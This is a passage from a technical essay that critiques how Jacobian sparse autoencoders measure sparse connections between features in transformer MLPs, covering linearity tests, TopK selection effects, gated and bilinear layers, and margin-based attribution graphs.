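| All are 0.02 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,024 |
| All are 0.005 | 0 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 are 0.3, the rest 0.003 | 20 | 6.7 | 20 |

The fixed threshold makes the second-row block look the sparsest of the three, although it is just the first-row block divided by four.

Farnik's reply accepted much of this. The post had already warned that the penalty shrinks the Jacobian, which makes the count unreliable. It suggested dividing by a norm that depends mainly on the largest entries before applying a threshold, as in the last column of the table. Farnik preferred the L4 norm, which uses fourth powers, or the L-infinity norm, which is the size of the largest entry, because the L2 norm depends too heavily on the size of the many small entries. Farnik also wrote that this normalization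 has its own problems. One problem is that a single unusually large entry makes all the others look negligible.

If the penalty only made the Jacobian smaller, all of its norms would fall at about the same rate. If it made the Jacobian sparser, the L1 and L2 norms would fall while the L4 and higher norms stayed roughly the same. In the paper, Farnik and colleagues found mostly the second pattern, with a slight overall shrinkage, on layer 4 of Pythia-70M over a million tokens. This answers the objection for the comparison between Jacobian SAEs and ordinary SAEs, but not for the comparison between trained and random networks, which was the commenter's target. Farnik agreed that more data on that comparison would be good, but did not consider it a central claim of the paper.

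The commenter also pointed out a problem that no overall rescaling can fix. If two output features each depend on a different input feature with a derivative of 1, the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Stretching the model's activations tenfold along the direction of one output feature changes the derivatives to 10 and 1, which lowers the ratio to $11/\sqrt{101} \approx 1.09$. The Jacobian looks sparser, though each output still depends only on its own input.

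Expressing each connection as a share of the output feature's activation would remove this particular problem:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{x_j\, J_{ij}}{y_i},$$

where $x_j$ and $y_i$ are the activations of the two features. Stretching the output direction multiplies both $J_{ij}$ and $y_i$ by the same factor, so $r_{ij}$ stays the same. For the pair of features that respond to contractions, in one of the example texts, the derivative peaks at 0.399, the input activation at 19.4 and the output activation at 6.2. That gives a share of about 1.25. The linear estimate thus credits this one input with more than the whole of the output, which already suggests that the estimate cannot hold all the way down to zero.

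### The linearity test

Farnik and colleagues ran two tests of their claim that $f_s$ is close to linear, both on pairs of features picked at random from those active on a real token.

In one test, they traced one output feature's activation as a curve while varying one input feature's activation from 0 to 5 and holding every other input feature at its actual value. If the input feature's actual activation was above 4, they extended the range to 1 above that activation. Of 10,000 sampled curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were JumpReLUs, which stay at zero up to a threshold, then jump and continue as a straight line. They counted scaled and shifted versions, including plain steps, as JumpReLUs. Most of the remaining 2% bent so gently that the slope at one point still predicted the rest of the curve fairly well.

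For the other test, they subtracted 1 from the activation of the input feature and measured the change in the output feature. If the relationship is linear, the output should change by the derivative with its sign reversed. The median activation of an input feature was 2.5, so the subtraction removes about 40% of a typical activation. In a sample of 10 million pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the size of the derivative nearly matched the size of the actual change in 97.7% of cases.

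Farnik and colleagues conclude that, for pairs whose curve is a straight line, the Jacobian measures the connection perfectly and a near-zero entry means almost no causal effect. The claim of approximate linearity appears in the preprint's abstract but not in that of the published ICML version.

The inference is sound for each pair that passes, but the penalty makes most pairs between Jacobian SAEs nearly flat, and the percentages include them. Such a pair passes the subtraction test when the derivative predicts almost no change and almost no change occurs. Suppose that subtracting 1 from the input feature noticeably changed the output feature in only 30 of a token's 1,024 pairs. A method that always predicted "no change" would then be right for 97% of the pairs without finding a single connection.

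Farnik and colleagues report that the share of linear curves is noticeably higher with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones, and they take this to mean that the penalty makes the function more linear. That may be true, but the penalty could also raise the share of straight lines by flattening many curves, and the percentages alone do not distinguish these explanations.

### The connections that the derivatives missed

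In a plot of the derivative's size against the actual change, most pairs lie on the diagonal, where the two agree, but a separate cluster of pairs has a derivative near zero and a large actual change. On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, 97.5% of 10,000 pairs lie on the diagonal, 2.1% are in the cluster and 0.4% are scattered elsewhere.

These 2.1% are the errors that matter for a claim of sparsity, because the Jacobian shows no connection where there is one. If the sample drew evenly from the 1,024 active pairs on each token, this cluster contains about 21 missed connections per token. The scattered outliers add about 4 more pairs per token for which the derivative is wrong in some other way.

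Whether 21 is many depends on how many connections the Jacobian shows. The paper plots those counts without stating them, but its table of average sizes allows a rough estimate for this layer. Across pairs, the average size of an entry has a mean of 0.0133 and a standard deviation of 0.0147. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, at most about 3% of pairs can have an average size above 0.1. If the entries for a typical token are distributed like these averages, at most about 30 of the 1,024 are larger than 0.1.

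A suitable score is the share of large true changes that the derivatives predicted. For a change of size $\Delta$ in input feature $j$, a true change $a_{ij}$ in output feature $i$, and a threshold $t$, it is

$$R_t = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : |J_{ij}\Delta| \ge t \text{ and } |a_{ij}| \ge t\}}{\#\{(i,j) : |a_{ij}| \ge t\}}.$$

With $t = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the derivatives predicted at most about 30 large changes and missed about 21, so $R_t$ is at most about 30/51, or 59%. This estimate assumes that the true changes in the cluster are all above 0.1, which seems likely given Farnik and colleagues' explanation of them. The sizes and counts also come from different samples of text, so 59% is only an indication. Still, derivatives can reach 97.5% agreement on a test while missing about two in five of the large changes.

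Farnik and colleagues found that most of the curves behind the cluster are JumpReLU-like, with the input feature's actual activation close to the jump. Subtracting 1 from that activation moves it past the jump, where the output feature's activation is zero, so the output feature loses its whole activation however gentle the slope was before the jump.

The TopK rule in the output SAE would produce this pattern. An output feature only slightly above the cutoff drops out when its own score falls a little or when another feature's score rises past it. In the second case, the input feature may have no effect on the score of the feature that drops out. The estimated number of misses also fits this explanation. With 32 active input features, 21 misses per token is about two for every three subtractions, and Li found that zeroing one feature in ordinary SAEs changed which features were selected in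 the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When a feature drops out, TopK usually replaces it with one that was inactive before, which the test could not record because it looked only at output features that were already active.

A jump in the SAE's selection rule is not part of the MLP's computation, but it still counts against the sparse description. That description is about connections between features, and the selection rule determines which features are active on a given token. A researcher who wants to exclude selection should compare the output features' scores before TopK and state that the claim is about those scores.

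### How far the test reaches

Subtracting 1 is a moderate change for a typical feature and a tiny one for the strongest. In the contraction example, the input activation is about 19, so subtracting 1 removes about 5% of it. The linear estimate then predicts that the output will fall by 0.4 from 6.2, which may well be right. If the input is removed completely, the estimate predicts a fall of 7.7, which is more than the output's entire activation. So before the input reaches zero, the output feature must become inactive or its response must depart from the linear estimate.

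The curve test covers the full range down to zero. If 10% of curves have a JumpReLU shape, then about 100 pairs per token have a jump somewhere in that range, and the subtraction test crossed only about a fifth of them. Larger changes should cross more. Li measured how the error grows with the size of the change, using ordinary TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. The measure is the length of the error in the predicted activations divided by the length of the true change, taken over all 32,768 features of the later SAE. Predicting no change would score 1. The median error of the derivative-based prediction was 0.017 when Li reduced a feature by 10%, 0.702 when Li halved it, and 0.739 when Li removed it.

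An error of 0.7 after halving a feature seems inconsistent with 97.7% agreement after removing 40% of one. The SAEs differ, and Li's function includes the attention layer and normalization as well as the MLP, but the difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap. Farnik and colleagues count every pair equally, so one feature that vanishes has little effect on their score if a thousand other pairs are flat. The same feature can dominate Li's error, which weights each feature by how far it moves. Li's error was also far smaller, 0.075 after removing a feature, for a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score instead of the top k. This again suggests that top-k selection is the main cause of the error.

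Both of Farnik and colleagues' tests change one input feature at a time, so detecting an effect that appears only when two features change together takes a separate test. They also start only from features that are already active. The layer with a hundred switches in the previous section shows how much these tests can miss. Whenever all its signals are above zero, the 100 signals and the one switch that is on are active, which makes 101 of its 200 inputs. Varying a blocked signal gives a flat line, varying the signal that gets through gives a straight line with slope 1, and only varying the switch gives a bent curve. So 100 of the 101 curves are straight (about 99%), and the derivative exactly predicts the effect of removing any signal. The layer does better on this test than the Pythia layers did, yet its output depends on all 200 inputs.

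Farnik and colleagues left out inactive features because a TopK SAE could not produce an input with an extra active feature. But it could produce an input in which one active feature goes to zero and an inactive one becomes active, since the input would still have $k$ active features. Such exchanges happen from one token to the next in real text, so any test of whether a set of connections holds beyond one input should include them.

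Directly testing all 1,024 active pairs on a token takes only 32 runs of the layer, because each run with one input feature changed gives the new value of every output feature. Testing each input feature reduced by 10%, halved and removed takes 96 runs of one MLP on one token. The same runs also give the scores of output features that were inactive before, if the researcher encodes all of them. Exchanging an active feature for an inactive one takes more work to test, because a dictionary of 32,768 features allows 32 × 32,736 exchanges, but a researcher can sample them or try only the features that are active on other tokens of the same text.

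### Later tests of derivatives against interventions

Some later studies compare derivatives with the real effects of changing SAE features, though they measure different things. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features in four combinations of model and SAE and checked whether the gradient predicted the direction of the change in the model's output. It did in 91% to 97% of the cases where the effect was not zero. Excluding zero effects is better than counting every pair, because flat cases can't raise the score. But predicting the right sign is a weak test of a sparse description, because a connection with a tiny derivative and a large true effect of the same sign would count as a success.

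*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which studies longer texts, has the opposite bias in its choice of cases. It built attribution graphs for conversations and tested only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. Each test added a unit vector along the source feature's direction at every token of a conversational turn, then measured the change in the target feature's score before selection. On 300 held-out conversations, the edge weights agreed substantially with the measured effects. This shows that strong edges are usually real, but not whether weak edges are weak. Because the scores were measured before selection, a feature that dropped out after a small fall in its score would register only as a small change.

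*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that avoids derivatives at a single point and the problem of units. It ranks the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients, which average the derivative along the path from zero to a feature's actual activation, and combines the results over 576 samples of data. It then keeps only the strongest $n$ connections and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities for the next token move from those of the original model. Plotting this change for many values of $n$ gives a curve, and the score is the area under it, so a lower score means that fewer connections are enough. The benchmark uses the same list of connections for all 50 test prompts, so it tests a stronger claim than local sparsity.

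Fillingham and colleagues applied it to a four-layer transformer with only 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Jacobian SAEs beat ordinary TopK SAEs at the two middle layers, by 24.5% and 9.55%. They were 14% worse at the last layer and about seven times worse at the first, where the scores were very small. The paper reports an overall improvement of 8.54%, but the scores it tabulates for the four layers add up to about 3.48 × 10⁵ without the penalty and 3.44 × 10⁵ with it, an improvement of only about 1%.

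A variant of the benchmark helps explain why the gain is so small. Fillingham and colleagues changed the reference from the original model to the model running on the SAEs' reconstructions, so that reconstruction errors no longer counted. The largest penalty they tried then lowered the third layer's score from 1.03 × 10⁵ to 0.095 × 10⁵. Measured against the original model, the same penalty raised that score from 1.57 × 10⁵ to 4.03 × 10⁵. The penalty made the connections sparser, but it also made the SAEs' copy of the layer less accurate, which a count of large Jacobian entries would not have shown.

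A sparse Jacobian for an MLP alone does not show whether the connections remain sparse once the layer normalization before it is included. A standard transformer normalizes the vector before each MLP using the vector's own mean and variance, so every entry of the result depends on every entry of the input. Farnik and colleagues leave this step out by computing the Jacobian from the MLP's input, which is already normalized. To include the step in their benchmark, Fillingham and colleagues had to replace it with an operation that acts on each entry separately, because the Jacobian with normalization takes too much memory to compute at every training step.

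### Gated MLPs in newer models

All of Farnik and colleagues' results come from small models with simple MLPs, in which each neuron applies an activation function to one weighted sum. Most recent language models use gated MLPs instead. There each neuron computes two weighted sums, $g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ and $u = W_{\text{up}}\,x$, and outputs $\sigma(g)\,u$. By the product rule, the Jacobian between two SAEs becomes

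$$J = W_y^{\text{enc}}\, W_{\text{down}} \big[\, \text{diag}(\sigma(g))\, W_{\text{up}} + \text{diag}(\sigma'(g)\, u)\, W_{\text{gate}} \,\big]\, W_x^{\text{dec}}.$$

Two diagonal matrices replace the single matrix of slopes, so the calculation remains fast. Farnik and colleagues expected the extension to be fairly easy, and they were probably right about computing the Jacobian.

The linearity test may give different results on a gated model. Suppose a gated neuron outputs $\sigma(g)u$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU and $g = u = 3$, and an input feature adds 1 to both $g$ and $u$ per unit of activation. The neuron's output is 9 and its derivative with respect to the feature is 6. Reducing the feature's activation by 1 lowers the output by 5, while the derivative predicts 6. Reducing it by 2.5 lowers the output by 8.75, while the derivative predicts 15. Other neurons may cancel such errors or add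 to them, so only a test on a real gated model can show how large they are for whole features. A commenter on Farnik's post asked whether Jacobian SAEs would still work on gated models, given evidence that transcoders do worse on them. Farnik and colleagues didn't test a gated model, so the 88% and 97.7% figures can't be assumed to hold for one.

The closest evidence from newer models comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with gated MLPs. For Gemma 3 4B, the paper compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP it imitates at each layer. Much of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. The remaining features did not match the MLP's Jacobian well. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons of the original MLP matched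 its Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

This comparison takes both Jacobians at the same input, so it does not test linearity. But it shows that a replacement layer can approximate an MLP's outputs while many of its features have derivatives unlike the MLP's own. Anyone who computes a sparse Jacobian through a transcoder therefore needs to test large changes on the original MLP as well, because the derivatives may predict the transcoder's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

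## Check whether features or neurons switch on and off

A connection between two features can be missing at one input and present at another because something between them has switched. A ReLU neuron may be on the flat side of its activation function. In a gated MLP, one signal multiplies another, so changing either one has no effect while the other is zero. The dictionary that defines the features can also replace one active feature with another, even where the network itself is exactly linear. A researcher whose derivatives failed to predict a large change therefore needs to know which of these happened.

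### Neurons that change sides

In a ReLU layer, we can calculate in advance which neurons a given change will switch on or off. If the input features change by a vector $\Delta$, the neurons' totals change by $B\Delta$, where $B$ holds the weights from input features into neurons. Each total changes at a constant rate between the old input and the new one, so it crosses zero at most once, and comparing its sign before and after shows whether the neuron switches. If no total changes sign, the derivatives predict the change in every output score exactly.

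A neuron $l$ that changes sign and ends with the total $z'_l$ adds an error of $A_{il}|z'_l|$ to the score of output feature $i$. If the neuron was on and ends at −1, its output stopped falling when the total reached zero, but the linear prediction kept falling to −1. If it was off and ends at 2, it now outputs 2, but the derivative predicted no change. In the small layer of the first section, raising $x_2$ by 3 at $(1,1)$ takes neuron 2's total from −1 to 2. That neuron's weight into $y_1$ is 2, so the error is 4, which is the entire true change.

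A neuron that barely crosses zero therefore causes only a small error. GELU neurons, such as Pythia's, switch on and off gradually, so the sign test is approximate for them.

A researcher can also use the weights to calculate how much an input feature must change to reveal a hidden connection. If only input feature $j$ changes, it must change by $-z_l/B_{lj}$ to turn on neuron $l$. For a near-zero entry between features $i$ and $j$, a researcher can list the neurons that are off but have a large product $A_{il}B_{lj}$, and check whether feature $j$ ever changes by that much in real data. In the layer with a hundred switches, every closed switch has to move by at most 1 to open its channel.

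### Signals that multiply

The function $y = x_1x_2$ has the Jacobian $(x_2, x_1)$, which is $(0, 3)$ at the input $(3, 0)$, so $x_1$ seems to have no connection to $y$. Even if $x_1$ increases to 300, the output stays at zero. But $x_1$ affects $y$ whenever $x_2$ is not zero, and at $(3, 2)$ the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is 2. Farnik and colleagues' linearity tests, which change one input feature at a time, would record a flat line for $x_1$ at $(3, 0)$.

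To find such a connection, a researcher can change features in pairs and compute

$$I = f(x+\delta_1+\delta_2) - f(x+\delta_1) - f(x+\delta_2) + f(x),$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ each change one feature. If the two effects simply add up, $I$ is zero. Raising $x_1$ by 1 and $x_2$ by 2 from $(3,0)$ gives $8 - 0 - 6 + 0 = 2$. With 32 active features, testing every pair once takes 496 runs of the layer, plus 33 for the single changes and the unchanged input.

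Second derivatives also reveal a product, since the mixed second derivative of $x_1x_2$ is 1 at every input, including $(3,0)$. But they cannot reveal a ReLU neuron that is off.

The gated MLPs in most recent language models contain products of this kind. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on activation sparsity in MLPs, the most widely used version is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$, and outputs $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for very positive $z$. The neuron can hide a connection in two ways. When $g$ is very negative, the neuron is off, much like a ReLU neuron, and its derivatives don't show what $u$ depends on. When $g$ is large and positive, the neuron outputs roughly $g \times u$, so the influence of each factor depends on the current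 value of the other.

### Why bilinear layers are easier to check

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the SiLU, so each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, report that such layers beat ordinary ReLU MLPs at language modeling and do almost as well as SwiGLU. If $w_l$ and $v_l$ are neuron $l$'s two sets of incoming weights, and $P_{al}$ is its weight into output $a$, then

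$$y_a = \sum_l P_{al}\,(w_l \cdot x)(v_l \cdot x) = x^\top Q_a\, x, \qquad J_{aj}(x) = 2\sum_k (Q_a)_{jk}\, x_k.$$

The symmetric matrix $Q_a$ depends only on the weights, and its entry $(Q_a)_{jk}$ gives the strength of the interaction between inputs $j$ and $k$. Each Jacobian entry is a weighted sum of the inputs, so doubling the input doubles the Jacobian, and the Jacobian at the sum of two inputs is the sum of their Jacobians.

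A sparse Jacobian at one input shows only that the interactions with whatever is present in that input are weak or cancel. But because the Jacobian is linear in the input, measuring it at enough inputs determines it at every other input. If the input vector has 512 entries, 512 linearly independent inputs are enough. For $y = x_1x_2$, the Jacobians at $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are $(0,3)$ and $(2,0)$, and together they determine that the Jacobian at any input $(a, b)$ is $(b, a)$. An entry that is exactly zero at a full set of linearly independent inputs is therefore zero everywhere. For a general ReLU layer, no finite sample of inputs can establish that an entry is zero everywhere without looking at the layer's weights.

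One can also split $Q_a$ into perpendicular directions $v_i$, its eigenvectors, each with a weight $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue:

$$y_a = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

This gives $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$ for the product. The two squares cancel when only one signal is present, and the first square is larger when both are present and positive.

Pearce and colleagues found the same arrangement between SAE features in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories. One output feature, which makes positive words more likely, becomes active only if two kinds of input feature are present, one for negations such as "not" and one that makes negative words such as "bad" more likely. Two eigenvalues of the output feature's matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone excites both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel out, but adding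 a negation makes the positive contribution larger than the negative one. At a token with no negation, the derivative from the sentiment feature to the output feature should therefore be close to zero, although this connection is one of the output feature's strongest.

Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also tested output features more generally in three bilinear transformers. For most features, an approximation from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation on inputs where the feature was active. This makes the interactions low-rank but not necessarily sparse, because one eigenvector can mix hundreds of input features. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), decomposes bilinear MLPs into eigenvector features with sparse interactions, but this isn't direct evidence about connections between SAE features.

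### Sparse descriptions of ordinary gated MLPs

Few widely used models have bilinear layers, and the evidence on SwiGLU and similar layers is mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, none of which has gated MLPs. At equal sparsity, the transcoders were at least as accurate as the SAEs, and the gap seemed to widen in larger models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries for the gated Gemma 2 models, instead reports that substituting its transcoders for the MLPs of a Gemma 2 model raised the model's loss more than substituting SAEs of the same sparsity. It names the gated MLPs as a possible reason, but also suggests that JumpReLU and other training improvements help SAEs more than transcoders. The two comparisons differ in too many ways to show how much of the reversal comes from gating.

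Arora and colleagues did find sparse circuits in a gated model, Llama 3.1 8B, where roughly 200 neurons are behind subject-verb agreement. Their attribution method handles products by adjusting the gradients. It writes SiLU as $g$ times a factor, holds that factor at its current value, and halves every gradient that passes through a product. Without the halving, the method would count a product twice. At $(3,2)$, for example, the output of $x_1x_2$ is 6, but each input's attribution would be $3 \times 2 = 6$, for a total of 12. Halving gives each input 3, so the total is correct. At $(3,0)$ the output and both attributions are zero. The total is again correct, but it doesn't show that $x_1$ would matter if $x_2$ rose. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits by ablating neurons in the original model, so their result doesn't depend on the adjusted gradients being accurate. However, it comes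 from four kinds of templated sentence, and their definition of a circuit allows both the neurons and the connections to depend on the input.

A gated neuron has two incoming directions, which complicates any attempt to treat it as a feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that one direction is enough when the neuron is strongly active. In that range it is nearly bilinear, and

$$g\,u = \tfrac14(g+u)^2 - \tfrac14(g-u)^2,$$

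so a large positive output requires a large $g+u$, and a large negative one requires a large $g-u$. They therefore count each neuron as two features, one per sign, and keep only the most strongly active ones. After they trained a single linear map to correct the output, this pruned MLP matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately.

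The same work measures the mismatch between the Jacobians of transcoders and gated MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski flatten the two Jacobians into vectors and compute their cosine similarity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B it was about 0.3, so even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only about 9% of the squared norm of the MLP's. Transcoder features that copy single neurons reached 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder from two random starting points, most of the features that recurred were again copies of neurons. Sparse connections through features that don't copy neurons would therefore be poor evidence about the MLP.

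### When the dictionary changes its selection

A dictionary with a selection rule can switch features on and off even if no neuron switches. In a TopK SAE, a feature can switch off merely because another feature's score rose. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a feature's score only when it exceeds that feature's fixed threshold. Its features therefore do not compete, but a feature's activation still jumps from zero to the threshold when it switches on.

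Li measures how close each feature is to such a jump. Let $p_j$ be feature $j$'s score and $\theta_k$ the $k$-th largest score at that token. The feature's margin is

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if } j \text{ is selected,} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

A feature's margin is positive if the feature is selected and negative otherwise. Its size is how far the feature's score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the selection changes. For JumpReLU, the margin is the score minus the threshold.

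In five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models, each pair covering one layer and the next, the nearest unselected feature typically needed to rise by only 0.008 to 0.018 to be selected. By comparison, activation vectors at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M are on average 12 to 13 units from their mean. These small margins are why removing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases, as mentioned earlier. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

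When removing a feature changed the selection, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the next layer's activations. These features' activations typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their scores, because the activations jumped between zero and roughly the cutoff.

### The margin graph

An attribution graph normally ignores these jumps. Take an intervention that multiplies the activation $u_i$ of one upstream feature by $\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0$ removes it. Let $W_{ji}$ be the derivative of downstream score $j$ with respect to that activation. To first order, the downstream scores change by $\widehat{\Delta p} = (\alpha - 1)\,u_i\,W_{:i}$, where $W_{:i}$ is the column of $W$ for the upstream feature. Li compares two ways of turning this into activations:

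$$\hat z^{\text{standard}}_j = \begin{cases} p_j + \widehat{\Delta p}_j & \text{if } j \text{ was already selected,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

$$\hat z^{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

Here $p$ contains all the downstream scores before the intervention. The standard graph (the usual attribution graph) keeps the original selection. The margin graph applies the predicted change to every score, selected or not, and runs TopK again.

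Suppose $k = 2$ and we remove an upstream feature with an activation of 2. The derivatives of four downstream scores with respect to this feature are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.

| Feature | Score before | Margin | Predicted score change | Predicted score | Standard graph's activation | Margin graph's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.1 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
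| 3 | 2.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network is linear over this change, the margin graph is exactly right. Feature 2 has switched off and feature 3 has switched on. The standard graph's error is 0.91 times the length of the true change, only slightly better than the error of 1 from predicting no change. Feature 3 has the weakest nonzero derivative in the column, yet its activation changes the most.

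Li's first theorem shows that the margin graph gives the exact activations whenever the part of the network between the two SAEs is affine along the intervention, meaning that $f(x + tv) = f(x) + tJv$ for every $t$ from 0 to 1. The scores are an affine function of the downstream vector, so the predicted scores are exact, and applying TopK to them gives the exact activations. A corollary gives a lower bound on the standard graph's relative error. The standard graph predicts no change for a feature that enters, so if entering features make up a share $s$ of the squared change, its relative error is at least $\sqrt{s}$. In the example, $s = 3.1^2/19.61 = 0.49$, so the relative error is at least 0.70.

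Real networks curve, and another theorem bounds the damage. Suppose the Jacobian changes along the intervention $v$ by at most $L_v t\|v\|$ after a fraction $t$ of the way. Integrating this along the path shows that the predicted score of feature $j$ is wrong by at most

$$\varepsilon_j = \tfrac12\,\|e_j\|\,L_v\,\|v\|^2,$$

where $e_j$ is the encoder's row for that feature. A feature is certain to end up as predicted if its predicted margin is larger than its own $\varepsilon_j$ plus the largest such bound on the other side of the cutoff. In the table, features 2 and 3 end up 0.5 apart, so the predicted swap is safe if no score is wrong by as much as 0.25. Halving the intervention cuts the bound to a quarter. Li estimated $L_v$ from three points on each path and applied the test to held-out tokens. It accepted 59% to 87% of the predicted selection states, and none of those was wrong. Three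 points can miss a sharp bend between them, so this supports the test without turning it into a guarantee for real networks.

### How much of the error comes from the network

The median errors after removing one feature show how much of the trouble comes from the selection rule:

| SAE pair | Selection rule | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
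| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | TopK | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last two rows, which cover the same model and layers, confirm the gap between selection rules noted earlier. The standard graph's error with ReLU is less than a tenth of its error with TopK. Removing a feature from the ReLU dictionary still moved some downstream feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU activation is continuous at zero, so a feature can cross zero with only a small change in its value.

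The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two dictionaries come from different training libraries and had different amounts of training data. The counts of interventions also imply that about 87 features were active per token in the ReLU dictionary, against 16 in the TopK one, so removing a single feature was probably a smaller change in the ReLU dictionary. The first row gives cleaner evidence, because both graphs use the same derivatives of the same network. Selecting again removes 84% of the error, and by Li's first theorem, the remaining error must come from the network's curvature.

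Predictions also need to account for the cutoff moving. Li tried a version that lets features enter and leave but compares each new score with the old cutoff. Pooled over removing, halving and slightly reducing a feature, its median error on the first pair was 0.516, compared with 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph. The derivative alone is also not enough to predict which features will enter. Given the true number of entering features, choosing those with the largest predicted rise identified 2.6% of them, choosing those closest to the cutoff identified 43%, and ranking by predicted score, which combines the two, identified 85%.

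The margin graph is less accurate when several features are removed at once. On SAEs that Li trained, its error rose from 0.287 with two features removed to 0.458 with sixteen, where the standard graph's error was 0.551. On the public pair at layers 3 and 4, where removing sixteen features removes every active one, the margin graph was slightly worse than the standard graph, at 0.670 against 0.631. Two published corrections, integrated gradients and a recalculation of the attention weights, also became more accurate when Li added the second selection step.

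A small Jacobian entry can therefore be accurate for a feature's score but wrong for its activation. TopK makes every feature's activation depend on its competitors' scores, so a sparse matrix of score derivatives does not imply sparse connections between activations. The cutoff also affects whether two dictionaries give the same connections. Li rewrote the connections found with one SAE pair in terms of a pair trained from a different random seed. This reproduced 85% of the squared size of the connections among the first pair's active features, but only 47% when restricted to the second pair's active features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference.

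### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

A more accurate prediction of the features ought to give a more accurate prediction of what the model does. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement, using the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Each intervention removed or weakened one feature at layer 3. Li then inserted the predicted layer 4 activations into the model, let it run on, and compared the shift in its preference for the correct verb form with the shift that the real intervention caused. On the 4,893 interventions with a large enough true effect, the mean errors were as follows:

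| What Li inserted at layer 4 | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's activations | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's activations plus random new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's activations | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change. Its remaining mistakes about the features cannot be the main problem, because even perfect knowledge of the features (the row for the exact activations) gave a worse result than predicting no change.

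An SAE never reproduces an activation vector exactly, and the residual is the difference between the vector and its reconstruction. The problem is that Li's patch changes the features but keeps the residual from before the intervention. In the real model, the residual changes too, and it changes most when some features switch off and others switch on.

Return to the example, and suppose that features 2 and 3 have perpendicular directions of length 1. An intervention that moves their scores by just over 0.05 each, in opposite directions, is enough to swap them. The reconstruction then loses about 3 units along one direction and gains about 3 along the other, a change of length 4.2, although the vector itself may hardly have moved. The residual has to absorb the difference. Li proves a general version for TopK. When one feature replaces another and all directions have length 1, the decoded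 change from the swap has a length of at least

$$\theta_k\,\|d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}}\| - 3R,$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the two features' directions and $R$ is the largest change in any score. In the public TopK pairs, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the real change in the activation vector. In the ReLU pair it was 0.045 times as long.

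The standard graph avoids most of this error because it omits the swaps. Adding only the margin graph's entering features to it raised its error from 0.146 to 0.247, more than adding the same number of random features did. The test covers one task and one pair of SAEs, so the ordering may differ elsewhere. Still, it is a reason for caution about newly selected TopK features, which may mostly redescribe nearly the same vector. To find which features switch on, a researcher should redo the selection, or rerun the model and encode the result. Anyone studying what the network does should let the real change, including the residual, pass through to the output.

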